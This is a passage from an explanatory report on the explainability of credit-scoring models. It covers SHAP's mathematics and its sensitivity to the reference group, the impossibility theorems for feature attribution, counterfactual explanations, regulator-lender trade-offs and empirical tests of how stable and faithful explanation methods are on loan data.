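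Under the proposal, a bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs across a variety of quite different scenarios. If the improvement is unambiguous and large, the supervisor could then permit the model even though it does not fully meet the explainability standard. To compensate, the bank would have to monitor the model continuously, control its data more tightly, provide human oversight and frequently test whether the outputs stay stable, with outsiders running some of the tests. It would also need automatic cut-offs for extreme conditions and would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. The proposal is stricter for capital calculations, where it would confine such models to certain kinds of exposure or set a higher minimum on the capital figure they produce.

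This is a different case for relying on an opaque model. It rests mainly on the model's record and the bank's ability to catch failures, with the explanation as supporting evidence. That makes it more candid than presenting a SHAP chart as a full solution. It also suits some uses better than others. A bank soon learns whether a fraud model was right, but a credit model's record leaves out the applicants who were refused, so the model can look better than it is.

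The proposal would allow these exceptions only where the "explainability gap is limited", but the paper also reports that no generally accepted measure exists of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A supervisor would therefore struggle to tell a small gap from a large one. Giving up explainability for better performance is also not always necessary. The paper notes a dissenting view, from OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. Human oversight can make up for a missing explanation only if the overseers notice when the model is wrong.

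A supervisor's exception would not release the bank from its duties to applicants, because neither ECOA nor the Consumer Credit Directive exempts models that perform well. A bank with permission to use a model that its own validators cannot fully explain would still have to write to each applicant it refused and accurately state the reasons.

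## What mathematics shows about explanations of a model

A lender that uses SHAP to find the principal reasons for a refusal needs to know what SHAP values measure and what they leave out. A model with two inputs is enough to show both.

### The Shapley formula with two inputs

Suppose a model uses two facts about an applicant, whether her income is low and whether she uses a large share of her card limits. It estimates these probabilities of default:

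| | Normal card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Low income | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An applicant with both problems gets 0.40. To divide the blame, SHAP borrows a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs have the values of people in a reference group. So the second bracket is the change in the average prediction when input i also takes the applicant's value. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1), and the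 first bracket is the fraction of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, and each gets a weight of one half.

When the reference group is people with neither problem, the starting prediction is 0.05. Revealing income first raises it to 0.10, while revealing income after card use raises it from 0.15 to 0.40. Income's share is the average of these two increases, 0.05 and 0.25, which is 0.15. Card use adds 0.10 if revealed first and 0.30 if revealed after income, so its share is 0.20. The shares add up to 0.35, the full difference between 0.05 and 0.40, and card use is the leading reason.

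Now suppose half the reference group has neither problem and the other half has only high card use. Their average prediction is 0.10. Revealing the applicant's low income first raises this by 0.15 to 0.25, the average of 0.10 and 0.40. Revealing it after card use still adds 0.25, so income's share is 0.20. Card use adds 0.05 if revealed first and 0.15 after income, so its share drops to 0.10.

| Reference group | Share of low income | Share of high card use | Total |
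|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Half neither, half high card use only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The leading reason has changed from card use to income, though the model and the applicant are the same and both calculations are correct. High card use is common in the mixed group, so it distinguishes her less. A lender can therefore choose the leading reason by choosing the comparison group, as it can with the two groups that Regulation B accepts for scorecards.

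Shapley's formula also hides an interaction. Compared with applicants who have neither problem, low income alone adds 0.05 to the risk and high card use alone adds 0.10. Having both adds a further 0.20. The formula assigns half of that 0.20 to each input, which is a reasonable convention, but the model contains no such split. An applicant who reads "income 0.15, card use 0.20" cannot tell from those numbers that more than half of her extra risk depends on the combination.

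### Correlated inputs

Lenders also have to decide how to fill in the unrevealed inputs when the inputs are related, and specialists disagree about this. Another model, for example, might depend only on card use, giving a default probability of 0.15 if it is high and 0.05 if it is low. The applicant's file also contains her postcode, which the model ignores. Half the reference group lives in her district, where everyone has high card use, and half lives elsewhere, where nobody does.

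One method averages over the whole reference group, whatever the applicant's postcode. Revealing her postcode then doesn't change the prediction, so card use gets the full 0.05 and postcode gets zero. The other, the conditional method, averages only over people who share the inputs already revealed. Revealing her postcode alone then raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.15, because everyone there has high card use. Postcode and card use get 0.025 each.

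Supporters of whole-group averaging want an attribution to reflect what the model uses, and the model does not use postcode. But their method requires running the model on people who do not exist, such as residents of that district with low card use. A real model has learned nothing about such people, so its output for them can be close to arbitrary, yet the explanation depends on that output. The conditional method avoids these imaginary people and takes into account the information one input carries about another, but it can assign half the attribution to an input that has no effect on the model.

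Whole-group averaging seems the better choice for a letter to a refused applicant, because a letter citing her postcode as a reason would be false. In a discrimination inquiry, it is misleading because the postcode share of zero, though accurate, doesn't show that the higher scores fall entirely on one district. An investigator would do better to compare scores between districts directly than to rely on either version of SHAP.

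### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even after the lender has chosen a reference group and a way of averaging, the applicant may misread the result. She is likely to take "card use counted against you" to mean that lower card use would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be badly wrong.

The problem appears even with one input, where SHAP subtracts the average prediction from the applicant's own. Two models might both predict a risk of 0.15 for an applicant using 60% of her card limits, and both average 0.10 over the reference group. In model A, risk rises steadily with card use. In model B, risk peaks at 50% card use and declines beyond that. SHAP assigns card use +0.05 in both models, even though paying down a little of her balance would lower her predicted risk under model A and raise it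 under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to any attribution method with two properties. A method is "complete" if the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average. It is "linear" if, for a model that just adds up separate effects of each input, an input's share depends on its own effect alone. SHAP has both properties when it averages over the whole group. So does Integrated Gradients, a method mainly for neural networks. (The conditional version of SHAP is not linear in this sense, since it gave a share to a postcode that the model ignored. It therefore falls outside the theorem, but its figures are no better a guide to what a change would do.)

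The central step of the proof shows that for any attribution figure and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss at telling whether raising an input raises or lowers the prediction. More exactly, her worst-case rate of correctly recognising models whose prediction rises and her worst-case rate for those whose prediction falls add up to at most 1, which random guessing already achieves. The same limit applies to whether the model responds to an input at all, so an attribution of zero does not prove that the model ignores it.

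The theorem needs two assumptions. First, at least one person in the reference group must lie outside the narrow range around the applicant that the user is asking about. Second, the family of models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently further away. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but a points scorecard is not, and SHAP gives the right answer on a scorecard. The theorem as stated does not cover boosted trees, because they produce steps rather than the sloping lines in the proof, but it is easy to build models A and B out of steps.

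This is a worst-case result, covering every model the family could contain, including strange ones that no lender would get by training on real credit data. A lender can also force its model to treat more missed payments as worse, but then people know the direction of the effect from the constraint, not from SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues looked at ordinary cases too. For a very simple family of one-input curves, they showed that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, took twenty cases from each, changed one input at a time and recorded how the networks' outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing about whether increasing an input would raise the output. LIME and other methods that use only points near the case could do better on simple tables of data, though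 not on images.

The proposed remedy is to decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and see how its output changes. If an applicant wants to know whether paying down her cards would help, the lender can lower the card use recorded in her file and score it again, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

### Two true counterfactuals

Suppose a lender uses the earlier model with low income and high card use, and refuses anyone with a default probability above 0.20. The applicant with both problems has a probability of 0.40. Either change alone would get her the loan, since her probability would be 0.15 with a normal income and 0.10 with normal card use.

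The lender can therefore write that it would have approved her if her income had been higher, or that it would have approved her if her card use had been lower. Both statements are true and, unlike the SHAP shares, don't depend on a reference group. But if the lender sends only one, she will probably take it for the reason she was refused, when the refusal required both problems.

An applicant could receive both statements here. With 500 inputs there may be thousands of statements, and somebody has to choose which to give. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) listed desirable properties of methods for generating counterfactuals and proved that no single method can have certain combinations of them. They distinguish five fundamentally different types of counterfactual, so two honest lenders could disagree about what a good one is.

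A dishonest lender can use that freedom to pick the explanations that suit it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found that even outsiders who know a great deal about how a company produces its explanations may be unable to tell deliberate selection from ordinary variation. Reproducing the stated procedure helps little, because it cannot show that the company followed that procedure or that it never looked at the alternatives. The paper concludes that rules have to set in advance how companies generate and report explanations. For lenders, such a rule might specify which inputs the search may change and how many results the applicant gets.

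### A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction

So far we have not questioned the model's estimate. Suppose applicants with low income and high card use actually default at a rate of 0.12, not the estimated 0.40. That rate is below the lender's cutoff of 0.20, so the lender should be lending to them.

Compared with people who have neither problem, income still gets a SHAP value of 0.15 and card use 0.20, because the Shapley formula uses only the model's predictions, not the true default rate. Both counterfactuals also remain true. Because these explanations are faithful to the model, they would be identical if the real rate were 0.40 and the refusal were sound, so they can't show which is the case.

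Defenders of explanations would answer that people can check them against what they already know. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) quotes Ribeiro and colleagues' example for LIME, in which a doctor sees the symptoms behind a diagnosis of flu and can decide whether to trust it. A loan officer could use knowledge of borrowers in the same way. If the explanation conflicts with that knowledge, something may be wrong with the decision.

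Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, tested that argument in the case most favourable to it, where the person's background knowledge is correct. They count a decision as wrong if the lender would have decided differently if it had known the true repayment probability of people with the applicant's recorded characteristics. By that standard, the refusal at 0.40 is wrong. They then asked what a person can prove from a conflict between correct background knowledge and a true explanation.

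One of their illustrations uses a standard set of 1,000 German loan records. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. In the closest counterfactual, she asked for 1,382 and was approved. According to LIME, too, a larger request counted in her favour. Nobody who knows about lending would accept that. Two people whose requests differ by 38 and who are otherwise identical should surely get the same answer, so the tree must be wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the imaginary applicant, in which case it was right to refuse the real one.

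The general result is similar. If similar people deserve the same decision and a counterfactual shows that they get different ones, then the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant, but this doesn't show whether her own decision is wrong. LIME supports a weaker conclusion. If it fits the model closely enough and reports an effect in the opposite direction to the true one, then some probability estimate nearby is wrong, though every decision nearby may still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a short rule under which the model almost always makes the same decision. For all three methods, they constructed cases in which the explanation exposes an error but the decision being explained is correct.

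The German example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. The researchers let the tree grow without limit so that it would overfit, and its accuracy of 68% was below the 70% that a lender would get by calling every applicant a good risk. However, the theorems do not depend on that tree. They matter in practice because nearly every model makes some errors, so learning that a model has errors near a particular case is rarely a reason to reverse that decision. It may be a reason to investigate further, and a validator who found the 1,382 result would be right to send the model back.

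Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do bear on the individual decision:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process, and different choices give models of similar quality that disagree about particular people. If 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her, a model drawn at random from that process is wrong about her at least 30% of the time, whichever answer is right.
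- **Wrong data.** If her file contains an error and the model would approve her with the error corrected, the lender has no basis for the refusal unless it doubts its own model.
- **Facts outside the model.** A signed contract for a better-paid job might change the estimate. On average, a lender that makes the best use of extra evidence makes no more mistakes than one that ignores it.

None of these is an explanation in the usual sense. The researchers consider only mistakes about repayment, however, and leave discrimination aside.

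### A regulator who sees only a summary

Neither a supervisor nor an applicant can read a boosted-tree model with 500 inputs, but a supervisor can tell lenders which models they may use. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analysed this as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants accurate predictions. The regulator also wants, for instance, a smaller gap between minority and other applicants, or better predictions for a recession. It sees only a short description of the lender's model, namely the linear formula that best reproduces the model's scores from a handful of inputs. It can dictate the weights in that formula, and the lender may then use any model whose formula has those weights.

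In equilibrium, the lender treats the inputs in the description as the regulator wants and uses the other inputs however it likes. Suppose a score uses past defaults and whether the applicant has a credit line secured on her home. Such a credit line might be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. If the description is accurate but covers only past defaults, the regulator can control how the model uses past defaults but not how it uses the credit line, which was the input that worried the regulator.

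The regulator could instead ban complex models and allow only formulas short enough to read in full. The researchers found that the better choice depends on whether a short formula more accurately approximates the regulator's own ideal model or the difference between that model and the lender's. If the difference is easier to approximate, the regulator does better by allowing complex models and controlling their descriptions. A ban is better if the regulator's disagreement with the lender is so large or so intricate that no short description captures it.

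Blattner and colleagues proved that, when the regulator and lender want different predictions for the same people, the regulator should base the description on the inputs that best predict where those predictions differ. If the regulator is worried about a gap between groups, those are the inputs that best predict who belongs to the minority, even if they are little help in predicting default. Most explanation tools are instead designed to preserve as much information as possible about the model's general behaviour.

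The researchers tested this on about 300,000 American credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Boosted trees predicted repayment from 518 variables, and the simulated lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The models did not use race or ethnicity. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses to measure the gap. Each description and each simple model used five variables.

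| Model | Approval gap between groups (percentage points) | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general description | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted description almost eliminated the approval gap, and the resulting model still predicted better than either simple model. This is good evidence for audits that look for a particular harm. The regulator uses the description to change the model, which is a more modest and more defensible use of an explanation than persuading anyone that a decision is right.

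However, the targeted constraint raised the prediction error by about 10%. It closed the gap in approvals between the groups but only narrowed the average gap in scores, from 10.1 percentage points to 4.0, so a lender that sets interest rates by score could still charge minority borrowers more. In the recession example, targeting hardly improved on the general description, with an error of 0.1555 in the bad state of the economy compared with 0.1564 for the general description. The comparison also used weak simple models. Real scorecards often use more than five variables, and the case for interpretable models rests on better examples.

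A targeted audit also requires the regulator to know which problem to look for. A description built around racial gaps may not reveal that a model misjudges the self-employed. Regulators could instead judge models by results and fine lenders whose loans go bad. Blattner and colleagues think this helps but is not enough on its own, because the results arrive late and a regulator cannot easily tell a bad model from bad luck.

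### Relying on a tested record

Some philosophers would drop the demand for explanations and judge a model only by evidence that it works. Their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the basis of a plausible but wrong theory of how cancer spreads, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations did as well. On this view, a lender that must choose between a tested model and an understandable one should choose the tested one.

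Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, gave this position a formal basis, which they call computational reliabilism. They were writing about scientific computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that a researcher can be justified in believing a result without following the steps if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She still needs grounds for thinking the process is reliable, and they name four sources of such grounds: formal checks of the program and comparison with real measurements, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Each of these needs its own support, so someone who relies on a test must be able to defend the test.

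In lending, this looks much like the model validation that SR 11-7 called for. Afroogh and colleagues want something similar across AI. Instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations, qualified experts would test predictions against real outcomes and certify the systems that pass.

A high accuracy score alone would not satisfy the philosophers. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended the theory to machine learning and discussed a program that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. The program scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán denies that the score justifies believing that anyone is a criminal, because no respectable body of knowledge connects the shape of a mouth with crime, and developers can produce a high score by choosing their data and settings. For Durán, reliability is a lasting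 tendency to get things right, and it depends on scientific standards and expert scrutiny as well as scores.

That is sensible, but it brings back part of what the theory was meant to do without. An expert has to know that the program relies on people's mouths before objecting to it. Here everyone knew, because the photographs were the only input. If a model has 518 inputs, an expert might need SHAP or a similar method to learn that it depends on an absurd one.

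Two other replies from the medical debate make claims about how people behave, which no theorem can settle. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' working understanding and the accuracy of the decisions they make with AI.

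#### Shifting populations

A test on past loans is good evidence about future loans only if future borrowers resemble past ones. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) states two conditions: the test set must be large enough, and the people the model is used on must follow the same statistical pattern as the people in the test. If both hold, the test is good evidence even if nobody understands the model. In practice, many models do well in testing and then fail because the population has changed or because the model relied on an accidental feature of the data.

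Credit models are especially vulnerable to changing conditions because default rates depend on the economy. A model tested through ten good years might treat a credit line secured on a home as a sign of strength, and it would predict well until house prices fell. An explanation that pointed to the credit line might lead an experienced lender to ask what would happen in a recession, which she could not learn from past results. Huang and Grote report the counterargument that explanations are at best a sanity check, and that better data preparation and automatic warnings about unfamiliar cases are more efficient. Such warnings would detect a change in the applicants, but they could easily miss a change in how a familiar characteristic relates to repayment.

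#### Rare cases

An overall record can also hide failures in small groups. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 100,000 applicants but for only half of the 200 who recently arrived in the country. Raising its accuracy for those 200 to 95% would raise its overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To find such failures, the lender has to think of which groups to check and test each one separately.

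Refusals also leave gaps in a lender's records. In the two-input example, the lender refuses everyone with both problems, so it will never learn from its records that their true default rate is 0.12, not 0.40.

The lender can find out by lending to some of them anyway. Out of 100 such loans, it should expect about 40 defaults if the model is right and about 12 if the true rate is 0.12. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large. The experiment costs money if the model is right, but it shows whether the predicted rate is accurate, which SHAP could not. A group with only five members a year would take much longer to test, and for those applicants neither a record nor an explanation of the model provides much assurance.

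#### Reasons owed to individuals

An applicant who is refused a loan and hears that the model is right 95% of the time cannot tell whether her case is in the other 5%. Huang and Grote distinguish approving a model from contesting one of its decisions. Experts judge whether a lender may use the model at all, and the lender must show that it is reliable. An applicant who contests a decision must find the error, and she needs information about her own case that a layperson can use.

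Counterfactuals, as lenders now supply them, may not help an applicant contest a wrong refusal. Suppose a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name and put a stranger's default in an applicant's file. The lender tells her truthfully that it would have approved her if her income were £5,000 higher. She may spend a year trying to earn more, because the explanation doesn't mention the default. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend the same, along with showing people the data the lender holds on them. She could then see the default and run the application again without it. If the model approves her, she has grounds for overturning the refusal that she would not have found in the lender's accuracy figures or the explanation it chose to send.

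## Tests of explanation methods on credit data

Bilodeau and colleagues' worst-case theorem does not show how often explanations are wrong about ordinary credit models. Researchers can study this without having people read the explanations, because faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model.

### How researchers score faithfulness

A common test is to change the inputs that an explanation names and record how the prediction changes. If the explanation attributes a refusal to high card use, the tester lowers the card use in the applicant's file and runs the model again. A large fall in the applicant's predicted risk supports the explanation, especially if changing randomly chosen inputs has much less effect. Some testers instead remove the input and retrain the model without it.

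Both versions of the test are hard to interpret on credit data because many inputs carry nearly the same information. A file may contain an applicant's card balances and the share of her card limits in use. Lowering one without the other produces a combination of values that no real applicant could have, as averaging over the whole group does in SHAP. Her predicted risk may also barely change, because the other input still indicates heavy borrowing, and a correct explanation then scores badly. Retraining avoids the impossible combination but tests a different model from the one that made the decision.

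Testers also repeat an explanation to see whether it changes. LIME works from randomly altered copies of the applicant's data, so two runs on the same person can differ. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) showed that with badly chosen settings, LIME gave the same borrower a different explanation on every run, while better settings gave consistent ones. But stability doesn't make an explanation correct, since a program that attributed every refusal to a short credit history would be perfectly stable and usually wrong. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME the most stable of the methods it compared on the German loan records that Freiesleben and colleagues also used. Yet only six of LIME's top ten inputs were also in the SHAP variants' top ten, and LIME's stability is no reason to prefer its list.

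A third approach applies the explanation method to a model that people can already understand. In a logistic regression, each input's contribution to the score is known, so the tester can check whether SHAP or LIME finds the largest contributions. However, a method that passes this test may still fail on boosted trees, which do need explaining. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the correct explanation for such models is usually unavailable.

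High scores also give limited protection against a dishonest lender, who can design explanations to hide what a model relies on. These scores don't measure whether people make better decisions with the explanation, so trials with fraud analysts matter.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to test tools that lenders could buy. They used credit bureau files on about 650,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built four models from these files, two simple ones with 44 inputs (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two complex ones with 652 inputs (boosted trees and a larger neural network).

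They then picked 3,000 applicants whose predicted default risk from the boosted trees was above 10%, their cutoff for refusal. Each tool had to list four inputs behind each refusal, because American refusal notices typically give up to four reasons. Five companies submitted answers, and the researchers added four sets of their own using free versions of SHAP and LIME.

One test compared the refused applicant with a "neighbour", another applicant with similar values on the four named inputs. If the model would approve the neighbour, something other than those inputs must have mattered to the refusal. Another test measured how much the predicted risk changed when the four inputs were improved. The table compares LIME with the tools that select the four inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, which are the inputs that most raised the applicant's predicted risk.

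| How the four inputs were chosen | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 point |

On the complex models, SHAP did well and LIME was hardly better than chance. Improving the four inputs that LIME identified as raising the risk even increased the predicted risk slightly, on average. On the logistic regression, LIME's choices moved the prediction more than SHAP's, probably because LIME fits a straight-line formula and a logistic regression is close to one. A lender that tested LIME on its old logistic regression scorecard would have learned little about how LIME would perform on boosted trees.

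Small choices in how SHAP was used also affected the results. Two other entries ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign. On the complex models, between 15% and 24% of these entries' neighbours were approved. An input with a large negative value had counted in the applicant's favour, so it could not be a reason for the refusal. A lender could make this mistake even if it calculated the SHAP values correctly.

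Even the best tools accounted for only part of each refusal. Improving the four inputs brought 13% of applicants below the cutoff on the complex models. Blattner and Spiess point out that they kept the changes within the range found in the data, that some applicants were far above the cutoff, and that no single input among hundreds has much effect. This last point conflicts with the law's assumption that a refusal has a few principal reasons. Even if a tool correctly identifies the four most influential of 652 inputs, those four may explain little of the decision.

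The neighbour test gives more encouraging results partly because it is more lenient. People with the same record of missed payments tend to resemble each other in other ways, so the model may refuse the neighbour because of inputs missing from the explanation. The test shows that the four inputs identify people the model refuses, but not that those inputs caused the refusal.

The researchers also compared the tools' answers for the same applicant. On the complex models, pairs of the best SHAP tools agreed on an average of 1.8 out of four inputs, and pairs of LIME tools on 0.3. The report's summary says that most of the disagreement among the best tools disappears after allowing for broader families of inputs and correlations between them, but the detailed results are less reassuring. Sorting the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balance or mild delinquency, raised agreement among the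 best tools only to 2.3 out of four. Agreement reached 3.1 with four product groups, such as mortgages and credit cards, where any two reasons involving a credit card counted as the same. The inputs that the best tools named did tend to be related, with an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

Giving applicants useful advice was much harder than naming reasons. The researchers asked companies for changes that could get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the boosted trees, the companies' answers listed an average of 62 changes per applicant and got an average of 36% of applicants approved. One tool got 98% approved, but needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. For the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes each, but about half of those changes fell outside the range the researchers had observed over 12 months.

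The evaluation is good evidence that the choice of tool matters, but a lender cannot use it to judge its own vendor's product because the report disguises the companies' names. The researchers also had no known correct answers, so they could compare the tools only with one another and with random or closely correlated inputs. An explanation can do much better than random inputs and still be too inaccurate for a legal notice.

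### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one explanation and against refusal according to another. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. Both explanations described the same prediction, so the interviewee was judging the model by whether an explanation matched what lenders expect, which is a measure of how persuasive the explanation is.

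The researchers then defined several measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's top four inputs as card use, missed payments, income and account age, and another ranks them as missed payments, card use, income and recent applications. The lists share three of their four inputs, but only income has the same position in both. If the methods disagreed on whether income raised or lowered the risk, no input would match on both position and direction.

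One study compared six explanation methods on several models, using German loan records and American records on reoffending. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, possibly because it has 20 inputs and the reoffending data has seven. They also disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression, even though people need explanations more for the neural network.

In a separate exercise, academics and industry staff chose between conflicting explanations of reoffending predictions. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A lender whose staff do this has no good basis for telling an applicant the principal reasons for its decision.

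*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement arises because many of the methods researchers compare calculate different quantities, not because the methods are faulty. A fair comparison has to hold the settings fixed, including the reference group, since changing the group can change which input comes first. The paper does accept that a method is unstable if it ranks the inputs differently on different runs with the same settings. This argument is a sound defence of the mathematics, but it helps the lender less, because an applicant receives one letter, and it may be unclear to both her and the lender which quantity the law's "principal reasons" refers to.

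### Retrained models and rare defaults

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) examines how retraining affects SHAP values. Lin and Wang trained boosted trees 100 times on records of 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts, changing only the random number that starts the process. All 100 models were about equally accurate. Lin and Wang then ranked each model's 79 inputs by their total SHAP values across all accounts.

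The strongest inputs were very stable. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. The order varied more further down the list. The amount the customer had paid in September usually came third or fourth, but it fell out of the top four in 22 models. One input from the middle of the list took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st. Lin and Wang suggest that lenders scrutinize unstable inputs further before putting them in a notice. They ranked inputs only for whole models and did not test the order of reasons for individual customers, which could vary more.

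SHAP may still be faithful despite this instability, because two equally accurate models may use different inputs and SHAP may correctly describe both. But the reasons in an applicant's letter then depend partly on a random number, and by the time she has acted on them, a retrained model may give more weight to something else.

In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) tested SHAP and LIME on UK mortgage records and two public datasets, and found that both became less stable as defaults became rarer. If only 1% of 10,000 borrowers default, the model has 100 defaults to learn from, and many different combinations of inputs can fit them almost equally well.

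*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows the effect in artificial data with ten inputs, in two groups of five whose members are closely correlated. Of the 20 pairs of inputs within the groups, seven had an unstable order across 30 trained models when the two outcomes were equally common. All 20 did when one outcome was five times as common as the other. Defaults in real credit data are usually even rarer than the less common outcome here, though the inputs may be less closely correlated.

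Training credit models to save lenders money can also make their explanations less stable. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, tested models that treat a missed default on a large loan as a worse mistake than one on a small loan. They used four public credit datasets, varied the default rate from 1% to 30%, and retrained the models 25 times at each rate. The cost-sensitive models saved money, but their SHAP and LIME explanations were significantly less stable than those of ordinary models, particularly when defaults were rare.

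Lenders can reduce the problem through their choice of model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME explanations of a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, scored 0.79 for stability on the German loan records. Explanations of three kinds of boosted trees scored between 0.64 and 0.71. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) recommends testing stability alongside accuracy when choosing a model. This seems sensible, though a stable explanation can still be wrong.

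### Rudin's argument and the accuracy gap

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid these problems by using interpretable models for such decisions instead of opaque ones, so that nobody has to wonder whether a separate explanation is faithful. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, a point Afroogh and colleagues later repeated.

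Rudin also argued that lenders need not sacrifice accuracy to use interpretable models, because carefully built ones often predict about as well as complex models when the data are tables with meaningful columns, as most credit files are. If so, a lender gains too little from an opaque model to justify the trouble of explaining it.

Tests on credit data usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tests a new type of model, large neural networks trained in advance on many tables of data, which make predictions directly from a lender's past loans. The table shows the paper's results on six datasets alongside those of Blattner and Spiess.

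| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US card applicants, about 15% default | 0.820 | 0.871 | – |
| Six credit datasets, 15% default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| The same six datasets, 0.25% default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

At ordinary default rates, boosted trees beat logistic regression by about 0.05, which is too much to ignore. When defaults are very rare, boosted trees lose this advantage, but the foundation model still leads by about 0.03. Lenders with few defaults therefore have the least reason to use boosted trees, and would also get the least stable explanations from them.

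These comparisons probably exaggerate how much worse interpretable models perform. The logistic regression in the American test had 44 inputs and the boosted trees had 652, so part of the gap comes from the amount of data each model used. There are also better interpretable models than plain logistic regression, such as additive models, which give each input its own curve and sum the results. One company in the American test submitted a model with only 20 inputs, designed to be easier to interpret. The report does not identify its score, but all six company models scored at least 0.844, so this one must have closed at least nearly half of the gap.

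A difference in AUC is also a poor measure of financial benefit. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) combined five complex models and raised the AUC by 0.014 over the best single one. At the cutoff they chose, the combination caught only six more of the 1,422 defaulters in the test than a random forest did, and reduced losses by less than 2%. This shows that a better ranking of borrowers can make little difference to lending decisions, though it doesn't measure what a lender would lose by following Rudin, because both models are opaque.

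Other results favour complex models more strongly. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, compared the two kinds of model on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. At each model's best risk cutoff, the share of defaulters above the cutoff exceeded the share of good borrowers above it by 40 percentage points for boosted trees and 29 for logistic regression. With a gap that wide between the models, a lender that kept the simpler one would refuse many more good customers or accept many more bad ones.

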